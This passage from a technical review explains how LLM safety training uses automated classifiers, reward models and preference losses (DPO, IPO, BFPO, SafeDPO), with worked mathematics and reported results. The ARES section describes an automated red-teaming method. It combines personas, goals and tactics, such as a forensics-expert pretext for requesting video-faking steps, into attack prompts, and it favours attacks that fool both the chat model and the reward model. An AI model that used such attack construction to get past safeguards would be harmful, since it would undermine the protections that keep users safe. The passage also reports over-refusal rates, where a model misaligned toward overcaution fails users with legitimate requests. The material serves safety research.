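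Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with people's on 200 answers from their later safety tests. It agreed with people on 93% of them, compared with 84.5% for Llama Guard 2, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers that it had passed as safe. This is evidence against GPT-4o-mini being too strict, but none of the 200 answers came from the datasets in the audit. The audit's exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though there is still a real difference between "safer" and "safe" answers.

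The Zephyr experiment avoided the problem, because its safety labels came from the classifier and not from the dataset's comparisons.

### How a good classifier can be wrong half the time

When most answers are safe, even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong labels. Suppose that 10% of 18,000 answers are harmful, and that a classifier is right 90% of the time on both harmful and safe answers. It would flag 1,620 of the 1,800 harmful answers, but also 1,620 of the 16,200 safe ones, so half of the answers it flagged would be safe.

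| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,620 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Safe answers | 1,620 | 14,580 | 16,200 |

The classifier flags 3,240 answers, and half of them are safe. In general, if a share $h$ of the answers is harmful, and the classifier has recall $r$ and flags a share $f$ of safe answers, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-h)f}$$

The safer a model already is, the less a developer can trust the same classifier's flags. The classifier's precision would be 84% for a model that gives harmful answers 37% of the time, as Zephyr did on its test, but only 9% for one that does so 1.1% of the time, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct did on plainly harmful requests.

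The invented classifier's error rates are realistic. Across its six test sets, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5% of harmful answers and flagged 14.3% of safe ones. At those rates, only 38% of the flagged answers in the example would be harmful. The HarmBench classifier probably had a lower false-alarm rate in the Zephyr experiment than HaloGuard 2.0 did. With two answers per prompt, a false-alarm rate of 10% would let through 19% of the prompts that drew only safe answers, assuming independent errors, but only about 17% of all prompts passed the filter.

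If the classifier flags a harmless answer, a prompt that the model handled well can enter the training set, with a good answer marked as one to avoid. If the classifier misses a harmful answer, the filter usually just drops a useful prompt. A miss corrupts the training data only when the classifier flags the other answer to the same prompt, because the harmful answer then enters the training set labelled as safe.

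### Does it help to ask several classifiers?

One remedy is to take a majority vote of several classifiers. Gupta and colleagues' *RAG-Safety-Bench* combines Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, and counts an answer as unsafe when at least two of them flag it.

If each classifier is wrong with probability $e$, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

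$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

For $e = 10\%$, this is 2.8%. In the example above, the vote would flag 1,750 harmful answers and 454 safe ones, raising precision from 50% to 79%. Requiring all three to agree would cut the false alarms to about 16, but would also miss 27% of the harmful answers. A developer with plenty of prompts might well accept that, since most of the misses would only reduce the amount of data.

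Voting helps less in practice because real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all three misclassify the same 5% of answers, their other errors are independent, and each still has a total error rate of 10%. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time, and precision in the example is only about 65%. If all their errors coincide, voting gives no improvement.

In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), human reviewers found 45 harmful answers among 1,435 responses to harmless prompts. Automated judges flagged 352, and precision was poor even with majority voting. The reported error rates imply that only about 26 of the flagged answers, or 7%, were harmful. The judges reacted to sensitive words and missed subtler harm presented as information. The three-model vote in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) agreed with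 people about 94% of the time, but half the answers in its samples were harmful, and false alarms lower precision much less in such a mix.

Voting can even make detection worse. If each classifier catches only 40% of a subtle kind of harm, and they err independently, a two-of-three vote catches 35%. Differences in policy can have the same effect. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, but not misinformation. In the *RAG-Safety-Bench* vote, a false claim outside those four categories therefore counts as unsafe only if both WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 flag it, and Llama Guard 3 agreed less with people on misinformation.

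## How are answers ranked without human raters?

Developers use a reward model to distinguish between answers that a safety classifier labels the same, such as a curt refusal and a thoughtful one, or a vague harmful answer and a detailed one.

### Comparing two answers, or scoring each alone

Zhang and colleagues ranked Zephyr's answers with PairRM, whose design comes from *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023). The prompt and two answers are joined into one text, with markers between the parts, so that the model can compare each answer with the other while processing it. The model scores each answer, and the difference between the scores indicates its confidence that the first is better. Jiang and colleagues argue that processing the answers together helps when they come from good chat models, since such answers may differ by only a few words but vary a lot in helpfulness or harmfulness.

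PairRM's result can change when the two answers swap places. Jiang and colleagues therefore shuffled the order during training, and their ranking method compares every pair in both orders. Ranking two answers this way takes two model runs, the same as scoring each one alone. For the 64 answers per prompt that Gupta and colleagues sampled, it would take 4,032 runs instead of 64. Each run takes little compute, however, because the version of PairRM released in November 2023 has only 0.4 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the HarmBench classifier.

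Most reward models score each answer separately. They are language models whose last layer outputs a number instead of the next token. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight such models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million preference pairs.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each answer 19 ratings, for qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and safety, and combines them into one score. Most of the ratings tended to rise with the length of the answer, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for wordiness.

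### From two scores to a probability

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one answer. If answer $A$ has score $r_A$ and answer $B$ has score $r_B$,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If $A$ scores 3 and the other answer scores 1, the probability that $A$ is better is about 88%. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

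Developers use the same formula to train the reward model. For each pair in the training data, the loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people chose. If people chose $A$ in the example, the loss is about 0.13. If they chose $B$, it is about 2.13, and training changes the two scores much more.

Different reward models score answers on different scales. *reward-lens* (2026), which examines the inner workings of reward models, reports typical gaps between better and worse answers of 4 to 10 points for an older Skywork model, but only 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Without rescaling, the formula would turn ArmoRM's gaps into probabilities of 50.5% to 52.5%, close to chance. But Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM with a factor that multiplies the scores and starts at 100. At that value, the same gaps give probabilities of 88% to over 99.9%.

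ArmoRM's raw scores therefore give a chat model a weak training signal. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training Zephyr against ArmoRM helped little because the scores were too close together.

### When the more helpful answer is the more dangerous one

In the earlier burglary example, instructions for picking the lock are more helpful than a suggestion to try the back windows, but also more dangerous. A reward model trained only for helpfulness would rank the instructions first.

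Zhang and colleagues keep PairRM's helpfulness ranking separate from the classifier's safety labels. They rank safe and helpful answers first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then harmful and unhelpful ones, and put harmful but helpful answers last. Helpfulness therefore counts in favour of a safe answer and against an unsafe one. A single ranking would not show when to reverse the helpfulness order.

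In the Zephyr experiment, PairRM's ranking could affect which answer was preferred only when both answers were unsafe. In those cases, the preferred answer was the one PairRM ranked as less helpful. Failure filtering had already removed every prompt with two safe answers, and when only one answer was safe, it was preferred regardless of PairRM's ranking.

That could go wrong, because PairRM may not measure only helpfulness. Hugging Face's *PairRM* (2023) page lists HH-RLHF among its training data, which includes comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers judged for harmlessness. If PairRM learned from those to favour the milder of two harmful answers, the procedure would count the milder answer as more helpful and train Zephyr towards the more harmful one. It is unclear how often this happened.

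ArmoRM is designed to solve the same problem within one score. A small network uses the prompt to set the weight of each of the 19 ratings, so that safety can count for more when the prompt is risky. Suppose a refusal gets 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, and a harmful answer gets 0.1 and 0.8. If safety has 80% of the weight and helpfulness has 20%, the refusal wins by 0.76 to 0.24. If those weights are swapped, the harmful answer wins by 0.66 to 0.34. The ranking therefore depends on whether the network detects that the prompt is risky, which is presumably harder for a well-disguised jailbreak.

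### Ranking by written principles

A model can rank answers by following written instructions about what makes an answer better, instead of learning from thousands of human comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, a model read a principle and two answers, then chose the answer that fitted the principle better. Anthropic then trained a reward model on those choices.

A language model can also use written rules to score a single answer. In *ARES*, a study from Amazon and Stony Brook University, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a model a policy with eight headings, covering matters such as illegal activity, weapons, fraud and misinformation. The model scores each answer from 0 to 5. A complete refusal gets 0, a vague partial answer gets 1, complete and detailed help gets 3, and instructions that a child with no criminal knowledge could follow get 5.

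Such a scale can rank two harmful answers, which a safety label cannot do, and rewriting a rule is much quicker than collecting new comparisons. But the scores depend heavily on the wording. Under these rules only a "firm and direct rejection" gets 0, so an answer that declines but discusses the subject in general terms may get 1. The policy also forbids tailored medical, legal and financial advice, which many users would consider ordinary help.

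### Reading the model's own representations

A chat model may already contain a usable safety signal. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) look for it in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. They give the model a prompt and an answer, and take each layer's hidden state at the last token, when the model has processed both. A linear classifier for each layer predicts whether the answer is safe, and a weighted combination of these predictions gives the answer's score.

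The researchers train these small classifiers on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then sample answers from the chat model and use the classifiers' scores to choose a better and a worse answer for each prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each pair of scores into a probability, and training moves the chat model's own preference towards that probability.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a base model without safety training, using three sets of harmful prompts and two safety classifiers. The compute figures in the table are relative to supervised fine-tuning.

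| Training | Unsafe answers, average (%) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 1 |
| DPO on the dataset's own pairs | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| DPO guided by hidden states | 21.4 | 2.1 |
| DPO with fresh answers and a separate 7B reward model | 17.1 | 688.3 |

The hidden-state method achieves half of the most compute-intensive method's improvement over ordinary DPO, using about 0.3% of the compute. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, though, it barely helped, with an average of 24.6%, compared with 25.7% for DPO and 25.0% for supervised fine-tuning.

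The hidden-state score measures only safety, so it could not replace PairRM in a procedure that needs a separate helpfulness ranking.

### How accurate are reward models on safety?

RewardBench 2, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report reward models' safety scores on it and their harmlessness scores on another benchmark, RMB. A dash means they did not report a figure.

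| Reward model | Year | RewardBench 2, safety (%) | RMB, harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 2024 | 96.9 | 59.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, used as a judge | 2025 | 89.5 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 84.4 | 69.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 92.2 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 94.0 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 96.7 | 82.8 |

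Safety looks almost solved if we consider only RewardBench 2, where the 2024 model does better than most of its successors. But the same model ranks last among those with an RMB score. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will rank a different set of answers well, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues advise against relying on any single benchmark.

### Repairing the reward model before the chat model

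Unlike either benchmark, *ARES* deliberately searches for a reward model's weaknesses. It searches for the chat model's weaknesses at the same time, and focuses mainly on prompts where both models fail. If a reward model gives high scores to harmful answers, further training against it will reinforce those answers.

The attacks come from the Safety Mentor, an 8-billion-parameter model without its safety training. It writes each prompt by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a forensics expert preparing a courtroom demonstration asks for detailed steps to fake a video of someone speaking. The Safety Mentor also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. The chat model then gives its own answer to the prompt, the judge scores it from 0 to 5, and the reward model is tested on the harmful material. Liang and colleagues distinguish three types of failure:

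| Failure | Chat model | Reward model | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Does not give a harmful answer | Scores the Safety Mentor's harmful answer highly | Reward model |
| Type B | Gives a harmful answer | Scores it low | Chat model |
| Type C | Gives a harmful answer | Scores it highly | Both |

The search starts with 500 rounds of random combinations and then favours whatever has worked. After a successful attack, ARES multiplies the weight of each ingredient by

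$$1 + 0.2\cdot\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\cdot\min\left(\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},\,1\right)$$

where $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's score and $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's. If the judge gives 5 and the reward model gives 20, the weight rises by 30%, up to a fixed cap. The search therefore returns most often to attacks that defeat both models.

To make the repair, Liang and colleagues first fine-tune the reward model on the Type A and Type C failures to score the safe answer above the harmful one. They then train the chat model by reinforcement learning on the Type B and Type C prompts, using scores from the repaired reward model. Both stages also include general helpfulness data and examples meant to prevent over-refusal.

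The chat model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the reward model was the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model that scores 92.2% for safety on RewardBench 2. On the older RewardBench, repair raised the reward model's safety average from 93.2% to 97.6%. Most of the gain came from the DoNotAnswer set, where its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. Its accuracy on harmless requests that sound dangerous fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%, and its scores for chat and reasoning changed by less than half a point.

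Liang and colleagues compared four versions of the chat model. The first was the released model, and the second had extra training for helpfulness. The other two started from the second version and went through the same two-stage repair, one with 10,800 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and the other with 4,000 failures that ARES found. The safety figures in the table are the percentage of answers that the judge scored 0.

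| Test | Released model | Helpfulness training | PKU-SafeRLHF repair | ARES repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam, safe answers | 27 | 28 | 67 | 96 |
| StrongReject, safe answers | 76 | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| HarmBench, safe answers | 66 | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safe answers | 69 | 74 | 82 | 96 |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 11 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 57 | 48 | 61 | 56 |
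| GSM8K, mathematics | 82 | 80 | 77 | 82 |
| TruthfulQA, truthfulness | 69 | 75 | 71 | 73 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 49.2 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

ARES made the model safer than the PKU-SafeRLHF repair did, with fewer than half as many examples. It also did better on PKU-SafeRLHF's own prompts. Replacing the Safety Mentor with one built on a different model gave almost the same results.

The side effects look small, but they depend on which model is the baseline. Compared with the helpfulness-trained version, ARES raised refusals of harmless requests from 7% to 10% and improved general knowledge by 8 points. Compared with the released model, both refusals and general knowledge fell by a point. Most of the apparent gain in knowledge reverses the damage from the helpfulness training.

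A further experiment suggests that repairing the reward model helped. When Liang and colleagues trained only the chat model, using 3,000 ARES attacks and the original reward model, it answered 86% of HarmBench prompts safely. The full procedure reached 91% with only 2,000 examples, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. This supports repairing both models, though it does not test which should be repaired first. The case for starting with the reward model is mainly logical, since the chat model learns from its scores.

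The safety figures deserve some caution because the same kind of judge helped find the failures and graded the result. Three security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. But these came from the search for failures, before the repair, and the judge might be less reliable on the repaired model's answers. A second ARES search succeeded on 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%, but it used the same ingredients as the first. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design ARES to defend against some other attacks, such as strings of odd characters added to a prompt.

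Reward-model errors probably matter more in ARES than they did for Zephyr. PairRM ranked each pair of Zephyr's training answers once, before training began. ARES uses reinforcement learning, in which the chat model keeps producing new answers and learns from every score, so it has many chances to be rewarded for answers that were scored too highly.

### What "no human annotation" means

Zhang and colleagues describe their procedure as needing no human annotation. This is true of the new data, since nobody labelled Zephyr's 18,000 answers or ranked the pairs that remained after filtering. But people had supplied many of the judgments the automatic raters learned from.

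PairRM's training data include crowdworkers' comparisons from HH-RLHF, people's votes between competing chatbots, people's comparisons of summaries, and GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM's training data are a similar mixture. Wang and colleagues report that 200 annotators in the United States rated one of its datasets. The hidden-state classifiers were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which people helped to label.

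Human judgment also seems hard to replace at this earlier stage. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared ways of filtering new preference pairs before adding them to a reward model's training data. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had already labelled raised the score by a further 0.9 points over language models alone. These were general tests, not safety tests, and newer language models may be better at filtering.

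"No human annotation" is therefore best understood as "no new human annotation". A developer can reuse an existing reward model on many chat models and pay only for computing time. The developer also inherits the original annotators' mistakes and their ideas about what makes a good answer. *ARES* repaired some of a reward model's weaknesses using answers written by another model, so fixing such weaknesses does not always require new human labels. Even there, people wrote the policy that the judge applied.

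## How do labels and rankings become a training objective?

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a formula that gives a high number when the model does badly. Safety labels and helpfulness rankings affect the model only through this formula, so two developers who use different formulas can end up with quite different models from the same labelled answers.

### DPO, and what a preference pair leaves out

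For each preference pair, the loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta d), \qquad d = \log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. For any answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, $\rho(y)$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The numerator is the answer's probability under the model being trained, whose parameters are $\theta$, and the denominator is its probability under the reference model. Therefore $d$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

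When training starts, the two models are identical, so $d$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the rejected one, $d$ rises to about 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

The formula comes from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward $r$ without moving far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem:

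$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's. The difference is $\beta d$. Putting that into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, with no separate reward model.

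But a preference pair records only which of two answers is better. In the earlier burglary example, both answers were harmful, but DPO still trains the model to favor the one the developer marked as preferred. The pair doesn't show that a refusal would be better than both.

### A target instead of a direction

The DPO loss keeps falling however large $d$ gets. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes how this can make a model drift too far and always give the same answer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes the problem to DPO's implied reward, which has no upper limit and can overwhelm the penalty for drifting.

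Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the logarithm with a squared error:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(d - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The constant $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$. With $\tau$ at 0.01, the target for $d$ is 50, and the loss is the same at 60 as at 40.

A model can reach the target and still favour the rejected answer, because $d$ measures only the change since training began. If the reference model made the rejected answer $e^{60}$ times as likely as the preferred one, then at a $d$ of 50 the rejected answer would still be $e^{10}$ times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes this point about IPO. It also applies to BFPO, which keeps the squared error but varies the target from pair to pair.

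### BFPO

Zhang and colleagues begin with an imaginary reward $g$ that combines safety and helpfulness. Let $a$ be the more helpful of two answers and $b$ the less helpful, and measure $d$ with $a$ in the place of the preferred answer. By the same algebra as before, the ideal model for this reward satisfies

$$d = \frac{g(a)-g(b)}{\tau}$$

A developer could therefore train a model by penalising the squared difference between the two sides. Nobody knows the true value of $g$, so Zhang and colleagues replace $g(a)-g(b)$ with a number that they calculate from the two safety labels:

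$$\ell = \tfrac{3}{2}S_a - \tfrac{1}{2}S_b - \alpha$$

$$L_{\text{BFPO}} = \left(d - \frac{\ell}{\tau}\right)^2$$

$S_a$ and $S_b$ are 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and $\alpha$ shifts all the values up or down. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\tau$ at 0.01, the settings in the paper's main experiments, the four kinds of pair get these targets:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | $\ell$ | Target for $d$ | Slope of the loss at the start |
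|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 100 | −200 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | 50 | −100 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | −50 | 100 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 | −100 | 200 |

The last column gives the slope of the loss, $2(d-\ell/\tau)$, at $d=0$. A negative slope means that training raises $d$, making the more helpful answer relatively more likely, and a positive slope means the opposite. At the start, the slope is twice as steep for a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer as for a pair whose labels match. It flattens as $d$ approaches its target.

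A target of 100 means changing the relative odds of two answers by a factor of $e^{100}$. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so modest changes to each token can compound to reach this target. If both answers are 200 tokens long, making each token of one about 28% more likely and each token of the other about 22% less likely is enough.

At these settings, BFPO is a small modification of IPO, whose target is also 50. BFPO reverses the helpfulness order when the more helpful answer is unsafe and doubles the target when only one answer is safe. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) also places BFPO within the IPO framework.

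### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimising the BFPO loss gives the same model as reinforcement learning with a particular combined reward. Their main theorem covers $\alpha=0$, and an appendix relates other values to the reward. For any $\alpha$, it works out as

$$g(y) = \left(s(y)+\bar{s}-2\alpha\right)\left(u(y)+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $s(y)$ is the probability that people would call the answer safe, $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s$ over the model's answers to that prompt, and $u(y)$ is the probability that people would find $y$ more helpful than another of its answers.

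Suppose half of the model's answers to a prompt are safe and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Safe answers then score between 0.25 and 0.75, with more helpful ones scoring higher. Unsafe answers score between −0.25 and −0.75, with more helpful ones scoring lower. Zhang and colleagues wanted this order. If $\alpha$ were 0, more helpful unsafe answers would score higher, so the shift is essential to the method.

The proof assumes that both answers in each pair come from the current model and that the labels match human judgments on average. One step also requires safety and helpfulness to be uncorrelated among the model's answers, which is unlikely on harmful prompts because the more helpful answer is often the more harmful one. If the two are correlated, BFPO still optimises some reward, but not exactly this one.

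The other assumptions don't hold in practice either. Zephyr generated its training answers before the final safety stage began, so they matched the current model only at the start. Failure filtering then removed every pair with two safe answers, and a fallible classifier supplied the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on public datasets whose answers came from other models. The theorem is therefore a good explanation of why the formula looks as it does, but experiments are needed to show whether BFPO works.

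### A toy example

Zhang and colleagues first tested the BFPO loss on an artificial model that can give only four answers. They compared it with DPO and IPO, which they trained to prefer the more helpful answer in each pair. In five runs of 1,800 steps, only BFPO ranked the answers in the intended order, while DPO and IPO ranked them by helpfulness.

The problem is small enough to solve by hand. The table shows the best fit for IPO and BFPO if the reference model gives each answer a 25% chance and $\tau$ is 1, as in the experiment.

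| Answer, from most to least helpful | Safe? | IPO | BFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 35% | 41% |
| 2 | No | 27% | 12% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 32% |
| 4 | No | 17% | 15% |

BFPO moves the helpful but unsafe answer from second place to last and still gives every answer some probability. This confirms that the loss works as intended. The comparison with DPO and IPO is lopsided, though, because neither had information about safety.

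### How much do the settings matter?

The tests of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ used a version of Mistral-7B with only supervised fine-tuning, so they concern full alignment training rather than a short final stage. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 30,000 helpfulness and 30,000 safety examples. The harmless response rate was 39.71% with DPO, 89.76% with IPO and 95.24% with BFPO. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore came with IPO, which uses a squared error but not BFPO's labels. That may not hold elsewhere, since IPO did no better than DPO in the Zephyr experiment.

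The next table shows the effect of $\alpha$. Helpfulness is the model's win rate on AlpacaEval.

| $\alpha$ | Helpfulness (%) | Harmless response rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.76 | 92.87 |
| 0.1 | 13.61 | 87.39 |
| 0.3 | 14.06 | 91.73 |
| 0.5 | 13.33 | 95.24 |
| 0.7 | 9.01 | 96.28 |
| 0.9 | 7.21 | 96.66 |

Raising $\alpha$ above 0.5 improved safety very little and reduced helpfulness a lot. At $\alpha=0.9$, the value of $\ell$ for two safe answers is only 0.1, so the model learns little about which safe answer is better. The result for $\alpha=0$ does not fit the pattern, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

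The factor of two between mixed and matching pairs seems less important. When Zhang and colleagues gave the mixed pairs labels of 0.75 and −0.75, the harmless response rate fell by only a point and helpfulness barely changed. With labels of 2.5 and −2.5, the rate stayed about the same, but helpfulness fell to 9.00%.

Changing $\tau$ had a larger effect. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the largest target from 100 to 10, and the harmless response rate fell from 95.24% to 81.45% and helpfulness from 13.33% to 6.4%. The stronger penalty presumably kept the model too close to its reference, which had no preference training yet. Zhang and colleagues caution that a different $\tau$ also needs a different learning rate and training length, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

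### SafeDPO: keep, swap or discard

BFPO trades safety against helpfulness within one reward, whereas *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a strict requirement. The goal is the most helpful model that never gives an unsafe answer, which amounts to setting the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity. In the formula for the ideal model, $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, so unsafe answers have zero probability.

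Any safe answer must then beat any unsafe one. This gives a simple rule for preparing helpfulness pairs:

- If the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

Kim and colleagues then train with DPO, adding a margin $\Delta$ when one answer is safe and the other unsafe:

$$L_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta d - \Delta)$$

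The margin provably does not change the ideal model, in which unsafe answers already have zero probability. The proof assumes that the reference model has some chance of answering each prompt safely, which is reasonable because it could always refuse.

SafeDPO's margin does change training. In the main experiments, $\beta$ was 0.1 and $\Delta$ was 10, so a mixed pair initially pulls almost exactly twice as hard as a pair of safe answers, and the margin is met when $d$ reaches 100. BFPO has the same ratio and distance, though the two teams derived their losses quite differently. On mixed pairs, the methods differ mainly beyond 100, where BFPO pulls $d$ back and SafeDPO's pull fades away.

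Kim and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and used the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K subset, which has about 27,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples. A reward model scored helpfulness on a scale where the starting model gets 0 and a model trained with DPO on helpfulness pairs gets 10. They also used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts, many worded to sound dangerous, and 200 harmful ones. In the table, Safe RLHF is a reinforcement-learning method with separate models for reward and harm, and a dash means Kim and colleagues did not report a figure.

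| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | Harmless, XSTest (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 45.5 | – | – |
| DPO, more helpful answer preferred | 10 | 37.6 | 14.5 | 0 |
| DPO, safer answer preferred | 0.5 | 75.7 | 81.5 | 4 |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe preferred answer | 9.1 | 49.8 | 26.5 | 0.4 |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 3.2 |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 12.4 |

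Deleting the pairs in which the preferred answer was unsafe hardly made the model safer. SafeDPO instead reverses the preference in many of those pairs, and even without the margin, it produced a model about as safe as the one trained with Safe RLHF. Training seems to require examples in which a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one.

The margin may also matter more than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call its effect on ordinary DPO modest, but when they added it to DPO with the safer answer preferred, the harmless response rate rose from 76.8% to 93.9%, and helpfulness rose too.

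SafeDPO refused about 31 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SafeDPO's strict safety requirement, which may make a model cautious whenever a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one. But SafeDPO took about 23 minutes to train, while Safe RLHF took nearly ten hours, including training its reward and cost models.

The 100% figure on XSTest depends on a GPT-5.1 judge. GPT-4 also rated all of SafeDPO's answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts harmless, but when five human annotators checked SafeDPO's answers to 100 of those prompts, they rated only 94.3% safe. They rated 93.2% of Safe RLHF's answers safe, so the two methods may be closer than the table suggests.

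### One bad pair, three objectives

Suppose a model answers the burglary request with lock-picking instructions half the time, suggests the back windows 30% of the time, and refuses 20% of the time. The developer samples two answers and gets the two harmful ones. The lock-picking instructions are the more helpful of the two.

DPO trained on helpfulness pairs makes the lock-picking instructions more likely. BFPO gives the pair a target of −50 and makes the window suggestion more likely. SafeDPO discards the pair. A simple hypothetical model can illustrate the consequences. It has a separate score for each answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. Training raises one answer's score by 1 and lowers the other's by 1.

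| | Lock-picking | Back windows | Refusal | Total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| DPO | 81% | 7% | 12% | 88% |
| BFPO | 15% | 68% | 17% | 83% |
| SafeDPO | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% |

BFPO makes the typical harmful answer less useful to a burglar, but the model refuses slightly less often than before. Although the safety labels determine which answer BFPO favours, its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it cannot directly make both less likely. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, so what it learns about refusing from mixed pairs should carry over to this prompt, but pairs in which both answers are unsafe do not teach it to refuse.

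Discarding pairs in which both answers are harmful also removes the prompts on which the model does worst. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 80% of the time, two independent samples will both be harmful 64% of the time, and exactly one will be harmful 32% of the time. SafeDPO would therefore discard two-thirds of the pairs from such prompts that pass failure filtering. Sampling more answers would help, since at least one of eight would be safe 83% of the time.

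### MODPO: a margin from a reward model

Zhang and colleagues' work followed an earlier attempt to extend DPO to several goals, Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, first train a reward model for one goal, such as safety. They then train the chat model on preference pairs for the other goal, such as helpfulness, with the loss

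$$L_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w}\Big[\beta d - (1-w)\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)\Big]\right)$$

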